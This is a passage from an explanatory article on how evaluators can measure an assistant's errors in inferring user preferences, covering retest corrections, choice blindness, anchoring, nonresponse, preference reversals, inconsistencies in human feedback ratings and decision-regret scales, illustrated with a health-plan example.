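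Meta also tested the model on more than 10 million users and found 5.4% more high survey ratings, 6.84% fewer low ones and 5.2% more engagement. This is good evidence that the feed changed in a direction people reward, but weaker evidence that the survey measures what users truly prefer, because the ratings come from the same question and engagement is the signal Meta had set out to improve on. Researchers in the field commonly assume that survey answers show true preferences. For example, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of the user's true satisfaction.

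### Correcting for unreliable answers

An evaluator can estimate how reliable the answers are by asking some users the same question twice and measuring retest agreement, the share who give the same answer both times.

Suppose each answer is right with probability *a*, and that whether a user slips the first time has no bearing on whether she slips the second time. With two possible answers, she gives the same one twice if she is right both times or wrong both times, so

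retest agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

In the health-plan example, suppose the evaluator finds a retest agreement of 74.5%. That gives *a* = 0.85, because 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The equation has a second solution, *a* = 0.15, which would mean that users name the plan they don't want 85% of the time. The retest cannot rule this out, so the evaluator has to assume that people are right more often than wrong.

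Of the 200 users whom the assistant misread, 85% give a correct first answer, which contradicts the assistant's inference and makes 170 mismatches. Of the 800 it read correctly, 15% give a wrong first answer, which makes another 120. The evaluator sees 290 mismatches, or 29%, and more than 40% of them come from users' wrong answers. Even a perfect assistant would show a mismatch rate of 15%.

To undo this, the evaluator subtracts the mismatches that a perfect assistant would show and rescales the rest:

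error rate = (raw mismatch − (1 − *a*)) / (2*a* − 1) = (0.29 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 20%.

The same correction applies to precision. Suppose, for illustration, that the Reels viewers' answers were also right 85% of the time, regardless of what the system had guessed. The old rules' precision would barely change, from 48.3% to 48%, while the new model's would rise from 63.2% to 69%. Random errors in the answers pull measured precision towards 50%, so the correction raises a good system's precision more than a mediocre one's.

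The retest needs a fair number of people. If only 200 users answer twice, sampling error alone leaves the retest agreement anywhere between about 68% and 81%, and the corrected error rate between about 15% and 23%. Sampling error in the mismatch rate would widen the second range further. The formula can also produce an impossible error rate, which is a useful warning. With *a* at 0.85, for example, a raw mismatch of 12% would correct to an error rate of −4%. If sampling error can't explain such a result, users must be agreeing with the assistant for some reason other than its being right.

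### Errors that repeat

The correction depends on slips being independent and equally likely for everyone. The table shows what happens when they are not. In every row, the assistant misreads 20% of users, first answers are right 85% of the time on average, and the raw mismatch is 29%.

| How users answer | Retest agreement | Value of *a* the evaluator calculates | "Corrected" error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
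| Everyone slips independently | 74.5% | 0.85 | 20% |
| 10% make the same mistake both times, the rest slip occasionally | 91% | 0.95 | 27% |
| 30% answer at random, the rest are always right | 85% | 0.92 | 25% |
| 30% remember their first answer and repeat it | 82% | 0.90 | 24% |
| 10% really change their preference between the two answers | 70% | 0.81 | 16% |

Mistakes that repeat are the most serious of these problems. A user who believes that the deductible applies only to hospital stays will still believe it in two weeks. Her two answers agree, so the evaluator treats them as reliable. If all the mistakes were of this kind, retest agreement would be 100%, and the "corrected" error rate would still be 29%.

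That calculation assumes that the mistaken users are spread evenly between those the assistant misread and those it read correctly, which may not be true. The freelance designer's misunderstanding probably shaped what she told the assistant, so her wrong answer to the follow-up agrees with its wrong inference. Among users like her, repeated mistakes hide the assistant's wrong inferences instead of making correct ones look wrong. This is why a bare question about the two plans gave 11%, and repeating that question would not have revealed the problem. An evaluator who finds high retest agreement therefore cannot tell whether the measured error rate is too high or too low. The evaluator can catch some repeated mistakes with comprehension questions and others by changing the wording.

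Random answering is also a practical concern. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe surveys that TikTok shows in its video feed, and concede that some users may answer without thinking. A retest catches only some of these users, since two random answers agree half the time.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Asking can also change the preference, particularly if the question begins by telling the user what she supposedly wanted. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people recruited online to compare two chatbot replies and pick the better one, a routine job in AI training. Each person judged 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected reply as the one the person had chosen and asked them to justify the choice.

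Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swapped choice "choice blindness". One participant had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rival reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

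The justifications suggest that the 91% overstates how far people had forgotten their choices. In 21% of the swaps, people drew on the substituted reply to justify their choice, as in the Lucifer case. In 34.5%, they drew on the reply they had really chosen, which was no longer on the screen. Another 35.5% of the justifications were too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it"). AI models did most of the sorting, with manual checks, so these percentages are less certain than the count of objections. Nine participants objected to none of their swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Many people seem to have remembered something of their original choice without objecting to the swap, and an evaluator would take their silence as confirmation.

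Insurance customers might well object to a swap more often than the participants did, since the participants were comparing unfamiliar texts they probably cared little about. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Wu cites earlier work on moral attitudes in which people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. But a user with only a mild preference for one health plan may be in much the same position as someone comparing two chatbot replies.

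The method goes back to a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a card trick to swap photographs of faces. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the swap affected what people chose next. Forty participants picked the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter handed them the photograph of the face they had rejected and asked why they preferred it. Participants later chose from all the pairs again. They picked the same face as before in 93.3% of the normal pairs, 56.6% of the swapped pairs, and 43.8% of the swapped pairs where they had not noticed the swap.

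The 93.3% is an ordinary retest agreement, and the formula gives an *a* of about 0.97 for it. The 43.8% doesn't fit the formula, because independent slips cannot bring agreement below 50%. With only about 80 undetected swaps, the shortfall could be chance. Undetected swaps may also have involved preferences that were weaker initially. The fall from 93.3% to 56.6% is much harder to dismiss, because the experimenters assigned the swaps at random and the 56.6% includes the swaps that people noticed.

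Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, suspected that task order explained some of the effect on ratings, because participants in the earlier experiments always rated the supposedly chosen face first. Their 32 participants in Singapore rated all the faces one by one, in random order, about six minutes after choosing. These participants had objected to 16.9% of the swaps. On average, they still rated the face they had really chosen above the one they had rejected, but the gap was 0.38 standard deviations after a swap and 0.68 for pairs they had not had to explain. When 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later, the gaps were 0.55 and 0.54.

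This is some reason to wait about two weeks after a user encounters the assistant's guess before asking the follow-up question. But the sample was small, and Taya and colleagues mention another study in which making a choice affected people's preferences for more than two years. It would be safer not to tell users the assistant's guess before asking them what they want.

### Showing the guess

Some evaluators show the user the system's guess, because correcting a guess takes less effort than answering from scratch. They might write, "We understood that you want the lowest premium. Is that right?" The guess can then act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls the user's answer towards it.

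Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, found that people rating items in a recommender system tended to rate towards the prediction on the screen, whether or not it was accurate. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, point out that the distorted ratings then go back into the system as evidence of what people like.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows the effect on measured error most clearly. In its experiment, 410 people labelled quotations from community discussions by theme, and only some of them saw labels suggested by a language model. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. People who saw the suggestions often adopted them, and when the researchers used those people's labels as the correct answers, the models' scores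 rose significantly. The suggestions also made people more confident in their labels, but no faster.

An evaluator who shows users the assistant's guess and counts their corrections will tend to find an error rate that is too low, because seeing the guess pulls users towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, compared each person's answer after seeing the advice with their earlier answer without it. It found a moderate pull towards the advice, whether following it would have made the answer better or worse. Time pressure seemed to strengthen the pull, which is a reason not to ask for corrections in a pop-up window that the user wants to close.

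The remedy for anchoring is to ask the user first, record the answer, and only then show the guess. If the company insists on showing the guess first, the evaluator can withhold it from a random half of the users. Suppose the answers contradict the guess for 29% of users who don't see it and 18% of users who do. Anchoring then accounts for the 11-point difference, and only the 29% should go into the retest correction.

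Agreement bias, a tendency to say yes whatever the question, has a similar effect but a different cause. A user may say yes to "You prefer the cheap plan, don't you?" to be polite or to end the conversation, and she might have said yes to the opposite question too.

The tendency probably varies with how people feel about AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people checking labels suggested by an AI system, which is a slightly different task. Those with a favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Those with a negative view changed more labels, including some that were right, but were more accurate overall. If the assistant's most enthusiastic users are also the least likely to correct it, its error rate will look lower than it is.

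Asking "Which plan would you have wanted?", with the two plans in random order, removes the yes. If the evaluator needs a yes-or-no question, a random half of the users can receive the opposite version. Suppose 75% say yes when asked whether they wanted the recommended plan, and 40% of the other half say yes when asked whether they wanted the other one. These add up to 115%, so about 15% of users would say yes to either. Of the remaining 85%, 25 points' worth reject the recommended plan, which gives a mismatch rate of 29%. The first version of the question alone would have given 25%. (This assumes that the users who always say yes have the same mix of preferences as the rest.)

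### People who do not answer

Many users will not answer the letter. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 reply and 174 of them contradict the assistant, which is again 29%. If all 400 who didn't reply would have agreed with the assistant, the mismatch rate for the whole group is 17.4%. If all of them would have disagreed, it is 57.4%. The replies alone are not enough to narrow this range.

The usual approach is to weight the replies. Yu and colleagues trained a model to predict how likely each TikTok user is to answer a survey, using facts such as how many surveys the user had answered before. They then weighted each answer by one over that probability. An answer from someone with a one-in-four chance of answering therefore counts four times, to represent that person and three similar people who didn't answer.

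The weighting improved their predictions most clearly among reluctant users. For the quarter of users least likely to answer, it raised the model's chance of ranking a video the user disliked above one the user didn't dislike from 71% to 85.5%. Guessing would give 50%. But they could only check the predictions against answers they had, so even these reluctant users had answered. If a user stays silent because she is unhappy with her plan, and nothing in her record shows it, weighting will count contented people in her place.

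A better remedy is to follow up with a random sample of the users who did not reply. The evaluator might telephone 100 of the 400 and pay them for their time. Suppose all 100 answer and 15 contradict the assistant. At that rate, 60 of the 400 would be mismatches, for a total of 234 out of 1,000. The raw mismatch rate falls from 29% to 23.4%, and with *a* still at 0.85 the corrected error rate falls from 20% to 12%. The retest correction makes nonresponse bias worse, because dividing by 0.70 magnifies any error in the mismatch rate by more than 40%. An evaluator with little money would probably do better to spend it on telephone calls than on more letters.

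### Preferences that change between questions

A user who gives a different answer the second time may have made a mistake in one of the answers or changed her mind. The best evidence on how often people change their minds comes from decisions about end-of-life care, where doctors routinely record patients' wishes and hope to rely on them later.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies that tracked the preferences of 5,711 patients on matters such as resuscitation, where to die, and whether to put longer life ahead of comfort. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their preferences. Preferences seem more stable in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025), which summarises earlier research as showing that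 wishes about life support and place of death change for "a significant minority".

Part of the difference may come from how Murali and colleagues counted changes. They classed patients as unstable if their preference changed at least once during a study, and the studies asked between two and seven times. Among the better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed. But mistaken answers would produce such a rise even if nobody changed their mind. If patients choose between two options and each answer matches their true preference 85% of the time, about 26% of patients with fixed preferences will appear to change over two rounds, and 56% over five.

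Slips are unlikely to explain all of the changes. Several of the studies linked changes to recent time in hospital, hopelessness, or a mistaken idea of the prognosis, all of which could alter what a person wants. If preferences drifted slowly, longer studies should find more change, but the review found no significant link between change and either the length of a study or the time between questions. That is consistent with slips, but also with preferences that change quickly and then change back. In a separate study that Murali and colleagues cite, terminally ill patients reported their will to live every 12 hours, and it rose and fell with their health and mood. The review's statistical comparison included only 15 studies and is described as exploratory, so it cannot settle which explanation is right.

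A developer might test a tool that predicts what an unconscious patient would want by comparing its predictions with wishes the patient wrote down two years earlier. A disagreement is hard to interpret because the tool may be wrong, the patient may have made a mistake on the form, or the patient may have changed their mind since.

Asking a third time helps to separate slips from changes of preference. In the health-plan example, the evaluator could ask on the first day, after two weeks and after six months. If users only slip, the first answer will agree with the third as often as with the second. If preferences change, agreement will be lower over the longer interval. Suppose agreement is 74.5% at two weeks and 65% at six months. A user whose preference has changed gives matching answers 25.5% of the time instead of 74.5%, a drop of 49 points. The overall fall of 9.5 points therefore means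 that about 19% of users changed their preference between two weeks and six months. The evaluator should use the two-week figure to correct the error rate, and should not count the 19% against the assistant.

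## Looking for choices that contradict each other

A retest cannot catch a mistake that a user makes every time she answers the same question, but changing the description sometimes can. Suppose the evaluator shows the two health plans to the 1,000 users twice, a few days apart. One page gives the premiums as $2,400 and $5,400 a year, and the other gives them as $200 and $450 a month. Both pages explain the deductibles and the odds of a large bill in the same words. On the second page, 240 users pick a different plan.

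Psychologists call a switch like this a preference reversal. The plans cost the same on both pages, so a user who prefers one of them must have picked the wrong one on one page. The evaluator knows this without knowing which plan she prefers.

### What a reversal proves

Suppose the evaluator takes whatever a user picks on each page to be her preference. If she switches, exactly one of the two inferences is wrong, because there are only two plans. If she picks the same plan twice, both inferences are right or both are wrong. So if *r* is the share of users who switch and *c* is the share who pick the wrong plan both times,

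error rate on the yearly page + error rate on the monthly page = *r* + 2*c*.

The evaluator can observe *r* but not *c*. Since *c* cannot be negative, the two error rates add up to at least *r*. Here they add up to at least 24%, so they average at least 12%.

This doesn't show which page misled people. All 240 errors could be on the yearly page, or all on the monthly page, perhaps because an extra $250 a month sounds affordable when $3,000 a year does not. A company that uses only the yearly page therefore can't conclude that its own error rate is at least 12%, only that at least one of the two pages has an error rate that high.

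The bound also holds whatever caused the switches. In the earlier retest, 25.5% of users changed their answers when the wording stayed the same, so careless slips alone could account for 240 switches. Slips still count as errors, but the bound will be a little low because it misses people who slip twice and so don't switch. At that retest's slip rate of 15%, 2.25% of users would pick the wrong plan on both pages, in addition to the 25.5% who switch, and the two error rates would add up to 30%.

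To find out whether the layout matters, the evaluator can show a control group the same page twice. The evaluator can also compare how many users switch in each direction. If slips are equally common on both pages, the two numbers should be about the same. If 200 of the 240 move to the expensive plan on the monthly page and 40 move away from it, the layout is probably affecting their choices.

The bound assumes that each user has one true preference. If 100 of the 240 users had no settled preference, the bound would cover only the other 140, and the minimum average would fall to 7%.

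The error rates so far are for preferences read directly from users' picks. The assistant relies on conversations and spending records, so the evaluator has to test it separately. One way is to give it two copies of each conversation, with the same amounts stated per month in one and per year in the other. If its inferred preference changes for 10% of users, its error rates on the two versions average at least 5%. This test needs no new answers from anyone.

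### Bets that people chose and priced differently

The classic evidence on reversals comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 paper, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a safe bet and a long shot, worth almost the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

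The students chose the safe bet 51% of the time but priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. 127 of them priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. Across the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed, choices and prices contradicted each other in 45.6% of cases. If each student had one preference in each pair, the error rates of the two methods averaged at least 22.8%.

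Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that a person naming a price starts from the amount to be won, then lowers it to account for the odds and the possible loss. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. This predicts reversals in one direction, and 42.5 of the 45.6 percentage points of reversals were in that direction.

The students seem to have cared which bet they got, even when they contradicted themselves. They had rated how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, from 1 to 4. When they chose the safe bet, the average rating was 3.10 if their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 if they didn't.

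In a further experiment, 14 students played for real money after long individual instructions. The experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider, yet 36.9% of cases were still contradictory. Lichtenstein and Slovic published the transcript of an interview with one student who chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but each time priced the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550 points against 400 for the safe bet. Retesting either his choices or which bet he priced higher would have shown perfect agreement, even though one method or the other was wrong about him every time. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also by Lichtenstein and Slovic, reports the same kind of reversal among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

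Economists were slow to accept this, since their theories assume that a person's choices and prices reflect the same preferences. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the reversals away. They suspected, among other things, that people take little care over imaginary bets, or name high selling prices out of a habit of bargaining. They paid some students a flat fee and let others play for real money. The prices contradicted 56% of the choices of the safe bet in the flat-fee group and 70% in the real-money group.

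Real stakes did not remove the effect, but they probably didn't strengthen it either. The students playing for money looked less consistent, but they also chose the safe bet less often. As a share of all pairs, which is what the bound uses, these reversals made up about 27% in the first group and 25% in the second.

In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to tell which answer caused the contradiction. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter then has her choose between each bet and $5 in cash. If she takes the cash over the long shot, her price of $6 was too high. If she takes the safe bet over the cash, her price of $4 was too low. If she prefers the long shot to the cash and the cash to the safe bet, her prices fit those two choices, but together they contradict her original choice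 of the safe bet over the long shot.

About 66% of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone, 6% from underpricing the safe bet alone, and 18% from both. Only 10% involved circular choices, though this figure may not apply elsewhere, since later experiments with delayed payments found a good deal more circularity. When a user's choice of health plan conflicts with the extra premium she says she would pay, an evaluator can likewise ask a third question to find out which answer to doubt, as long as the evaluator has reason to trust choices more than stated prices.

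### When two descriptions are not quite equivalent

Some well-known reversals are less clear evidence of error, because the two situations differ in a way that might matter. In 1996, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 if it was the intact one and $20 if it was the torn one.

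Hsee argues that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, whereas anyone can judge a torn cover. Seeing both dictionaries therefore adds information. Like the number of entries, a deductible is rather hard to judge on its own, so an assistant that asks for a user's reaction to one plan at a time may learn mostly how she feels about the premium. Under the informed standard, the evaluator has good reason to trust the side-by-side answer.

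Hsee's groups consisted of different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. Separate groups can still put a lower bound on the average error. Suppose the evaluator shows the yearly page to a random half of the users and the monthly page to the rest. If 200 of every 1,000 users would switch one way between the pages and 40 would switch the other way, the share picking the expensive plan would differ by 16 points between the groups. At least 16% of users must therefore be switchers, so the average error is at least 8%. This bound is weaker than the 12% from showing everyone both pages, because switches in opposite directions cancel out, but each user has to answer only once.

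The timing of a choice is harder to dismiss as irrelevant. Read and van Leeuwen had workers pick snacks a week ahead, then let them choose again when the snacks arrived. In the group that chose soon after lunch both times, 26% picked an unhealthy snack in advance and 70% took one on the day, so at least 44% switched. If each worker had a single preference about that day's snack, everyone who switched made one wrong choice out of two, and at least 22% of the group's choices were wrong.

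Someone can sincerely want to have an apple next Thursday and then, when Thursday comes, sincerely want chocolate instead. Counting this as an error requires deciding that only one of the two preferences is true, even if we don't say which. That decision is part of choosing the standard.

### Learning from people who choose consistently

Companies often see each customer choose only once, under one description. Goldin and Reck's *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018) shows how much an evaluator can still learn. It uses pension records from an American firm where, until 1998, new employees had to sign up to join the plan, and 49.1% did. The firm then began enrolling new employees unless they opted out, and 85.9% stayed in.

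Goldin and Reck assume that a default can pull people towards it but never drives anyone away. If so, the 49.1% of employees who signed up under the old rule would also have stayed in under the new one, and the 14.1% who opted out under the new rule would also have stayed out under the old one. These consistent choosers make up 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of them enrol (49.1 divided by 63.2).

To treat this as evidence of what employees prefer, Goldin and Reck must also assume that employees hired before and after the change are similar, that the default does not affect what people want, and that those who choose consistently are choosing what they prefer.

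The other 36.8% go along with whichever default they meet, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether they want the pension. The share of all employees who want it could be anywhere from 49.1%, if none of this group do, to 85.9%, if all of them do. To narrow this range, we have to assume something about how these employees compare with the consistent ones. If preferences are unrelated to consistency, which is the simplest assumption, 77.7% of all employees want the pension. However, Goldin and Reck found that groups with a larger share of consistent choosers also tended to be keener on enrolling, which is evidence against this assumption.

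They then made the weaker assumption that preferences and consistency are unrelated among people of the same income, age, sex and race. On this assumption, 70.9% of the default-followers want the pension. If people instead follow the default when the decision matters little to them, the figure is 56.1%. All the estimates suggest that most employees want to enrol, but the data alone cannot show which estimate is closest to the truth for the default-followers.

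The same difficulty arises in scoring the health-plan assistant. Suppose, ignoring slips, that its inferences contradict the choices of 114 of the 760 users who picked the same plan on both pages, or 15%. Applying that rate to all users would give 150 misread users. But we assumed that the true number is 200, so the assistant must have misread 86 of the 240 switchers, or 36%. A higher error rate among switchers is plausible, because people who are swayed by a page layout probably also give an assistant conflicting evidence about what they want. Without any assumption about the switchers, the assistant's overall error rate could be anywhere from 11.4% to 35.4%.

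### Contradictions in AI feedback

Developers train many chatbots on human ratings of their replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and usually treat each rating as the rater's preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in two collections of human ratings. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of very similar items as inconsistent if one person's scores for them differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

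Neither percentage should be used directly in the bound. The two replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, and people may reasonably score different replies differently. When Ghafouri and colleagues widened their search to more than 40,000 PRISM pairs with similar prompts, the inconsistent share rose to about 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs count as comparable.

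The PluriHarms pairs came from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request more harmful than the other. In the three they considered equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Raters as a group scored the second request 15 points lower, so some may have read it as a different and more innocent question.

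The repeated PRISM items are cleaner evidence. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Whatever that person's true score was, at least one of these is off by 45 points or more.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to the same reply from the same model, and sorted them into four types.

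| Type of response | What they think happened | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no preference but answered anyway. | The reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person formed a view on the spot, from whatever consideration came to mind. | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the item or misunderstood the task. | A reply that only repeated the question: 47, 1 | 4 |
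| Genuine preference | The person had a real view that was not yet firm. | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is good: 63, 85 | 1 |

Each type calls for a different remedy. Asking someone more carefully about "Hello" won't help if they have no preference. The Kanye West reply could seem balanced or evasive, so a developer could ask about balance and helpfulness separately. If people misread the question, the developer should rewrite it.

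The counts are less informative. They cover only cases selected because the scores disagreed, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The researchers also relied on their own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about an item. They classed every contradiction over a greeting or similar small talk as a non-attitude, but that result follows almost directly from their definition. Older political surveys provide better evidence that non-attitudes exist. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to some policy questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave months later.

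### Carelessness and noise

A simpler explanation for the "Hello" scores is that a bored rater was inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with an item's wording and subject. Their persistence counts against pure carelessness, though someone can pass an attention check and become inattentive ten minutes later. The variation is weaker evidence than it seems, since people may well be less attentive to greetings than to moral questions.

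Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the gambling experiments. The 14 students who played for money had good reason to concentrate. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) timed people's choices between bets and found that choices involved in reversals took longer than the others. Careless people would presumably have answered faster. The researchers attribute the delay to a mixture of uncertainty about what the bets are worth and a tendency to overprice long shots.

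Other researchers accept that people are trying but attribute more of the inconsistency to random error. Collins and James (2015) argue that randomness in choice, together with the effect of the method of answering, can account for the reversals. Randomness alone is unlikely to explain them. If people's choices and prices were each right more often than wrong, and their errors were random, a roughly even split in the choices would mean a roughly even split in the prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that the choices split 51% to 49%, while the prices split about 12% to 88%. For random error to produce that difference, the students would have had to choose almost at random, yet they mostly reported clear preferences.

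How an evaluator should handle inconsistent answers depends on how much of the inconsistency is random. Averaging repeated answers reduces random error, but if the monthly page pushes people towards the expensive plan, asking ten times with that page gives a more precise result that is still biased towards that plan.

Developers could also build a statistical model that allows for each rater's unreliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the data but object that the models would treat a missing preference and an unstable one as the same kind of noise. They also argue that the errors do not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

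That result uses a different definition of inconsistency, however. It compares how much a person's scores vary among requests on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary among requests picked at random. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones within a theme could look inconsistent by this measure. The verdicts also came from simulated panels of only five raters. Some verdicts changed even when the researchers kept only the *less* consistent raters, so small panels may cause some of the instability. The 13-point gap is a good reason to check whether removing inconsistent people changes a result, but it doesn't show that the consistent raters were right.

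### Consistent and wrong

Users who pick the wrong plan on both pages add nothing to *r*, the number in the bound that the evaluator can see. The freelance designer, for example, would misunderstand the deductible and pick the cheap plan on both pages. Changing the layout catches only mistakes that depend on the layout, so the evaluator has to vary whatever might be misleading people. In her case, that means replacing the word "deductible" with an example of a bill she would have to pay.

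Goldin and Reck's method has the same limitation. An employee who wants to save for retirement but always puts today's spending first may stay out of the pension under both rules, and the method would count that employee as preferring not to enrol. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar problem with ratings. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may give stable scores while answering a different question from the one the developer intended. Repeating the question won't reveal this, but interviewing people about how they understood it can.

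An assistant can also be consistent because it gives the same answer for every user. If it concludes that every user wants the cheap plan, it will reach the same conclusion from monthly and yearly figures, so its reversal rate will be zero. But if 400 of the 1,000 users prefer the expensive plan, it is wrong about 40% of the users.

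## Measuring regret after the decision

The freelance designer picks the cheap plan on every version of the web page, so comparing her choices will not reveal that the assistant misread her. If she later opens a hospital bill and wishes she had taken the expensive plan, her regret is evidence that the assistant may have misread her, which the evaluator could not have gotten by changing the layout. Companies already collect similar evidence when customers complain or cancel. But people regret decisions for many other reasons too.

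### The five-item scale

Researchers usually measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale. Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues tested it on four groups of patients who had made different health decisions (*Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, 2003). A person thinks about one past decision and says how strongly they agree or disagree with five statements. Each answer scores from 1 (least regret) to 5 (most regret). The table shows how a health-plan customer might respond to the statements as worded in the PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*.

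| Statement | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Neither agree nor disagree | 3 |
| I regret the choice that was made | Agree | 4 |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | Disagree | 4 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Disagree | 2 |
| The decision was a wise one | Neither agree nor disagree | 3 |

Her average is 3.2. The researcher then subtracts 1 and multiplies by 25, as Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, explain. That puts her at 55 on a scale from 0 (no regret) to 100. (PhenX Toolkit tells researchers to add up the item scores instead of averaging them. This would give totals as high as 500, so anyone copying its instructions should correct that step.)

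Moving one answer by one step changes the score by 5 points. A customer who agrees with the three favourable statements and disagrees with the two unfavourable ones, but never "strongly", therefore scores 25, even though most people would call her satisfied.

Average scores are usually lower than that. In 2016, Becerra-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of real health decisions. Across 44 of them, the mean score was 16.5, and the median study averaged 14.3. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a Canadian survey, reports a much higher mean of 28.8, but it asked people about the most difficult decision they had faced in their pain care.

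Calculating the share of people with regret requires a cutoff score, and researchers have not agreed on one. Hilger, Schostak and colleagues (2021), in *Time pressure predicts decisional regret in men with localized prostate cancer*, counted any score above 5 as regret. The Canadian survey treated a score of 25 as important regret, while Rühle, Wieland and colleagues (2024), in *Decision regret of cancer patients after radiotherapy*, required a score above 25. The customer who never says "strongly" scores exactly 25, which the Canadian survey would classify as important regret and the 2024 study as mild.

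The share of people counted as having regrets depends heavily on the cutoff score. Andersen, Butler and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, surveyed 748 people who had made decisions about life support for a relative or friend in intensive care. 73% of them had regrets if any score above zero counts, but only 19% did if the score must be 30 or more. Different cutoffs probably explain some of the spread in *Influential factors impacting treatment decision making and decision regret*, a review of prostate cancer research in which the reported share of men with regrets after radiotherapy ranges from 1% to 49%.

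### Single questions and cancellations

Some researchers measure regret with only one question. *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors* surveyed 3,408 men with one item from the scale, on average 16.5 years after surgery to remove their prostates, and found regret in 10.9%.

A single question fits easily into an app, but its scope matters. *Regret and Therapeutic Decisions in Multiple Sclerosis Care* (Saposnik, Bueno-Gil and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies of doctors' and nurses' regrets about their own work. In one study, staff rated the most important regret of their career at an average of 7.3 out of 10. In others, newly qualified staff rated their regret over the past week, and the averages were below 5. "Do you regret anything we recommended this year?" and "Do you regret your health plan?" could likewise produce quite different error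 rates for the same assistant.

Behaviour can also be evidence of regret. Returning a coat or leaving a health plan takes some effort, so these actions are more likely than a survey answer to be meant seriously. Behaviour can also match stated regret. In *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality*, a four-year study, people who regretted their choice of screening test were less likely to keep up with later screening.

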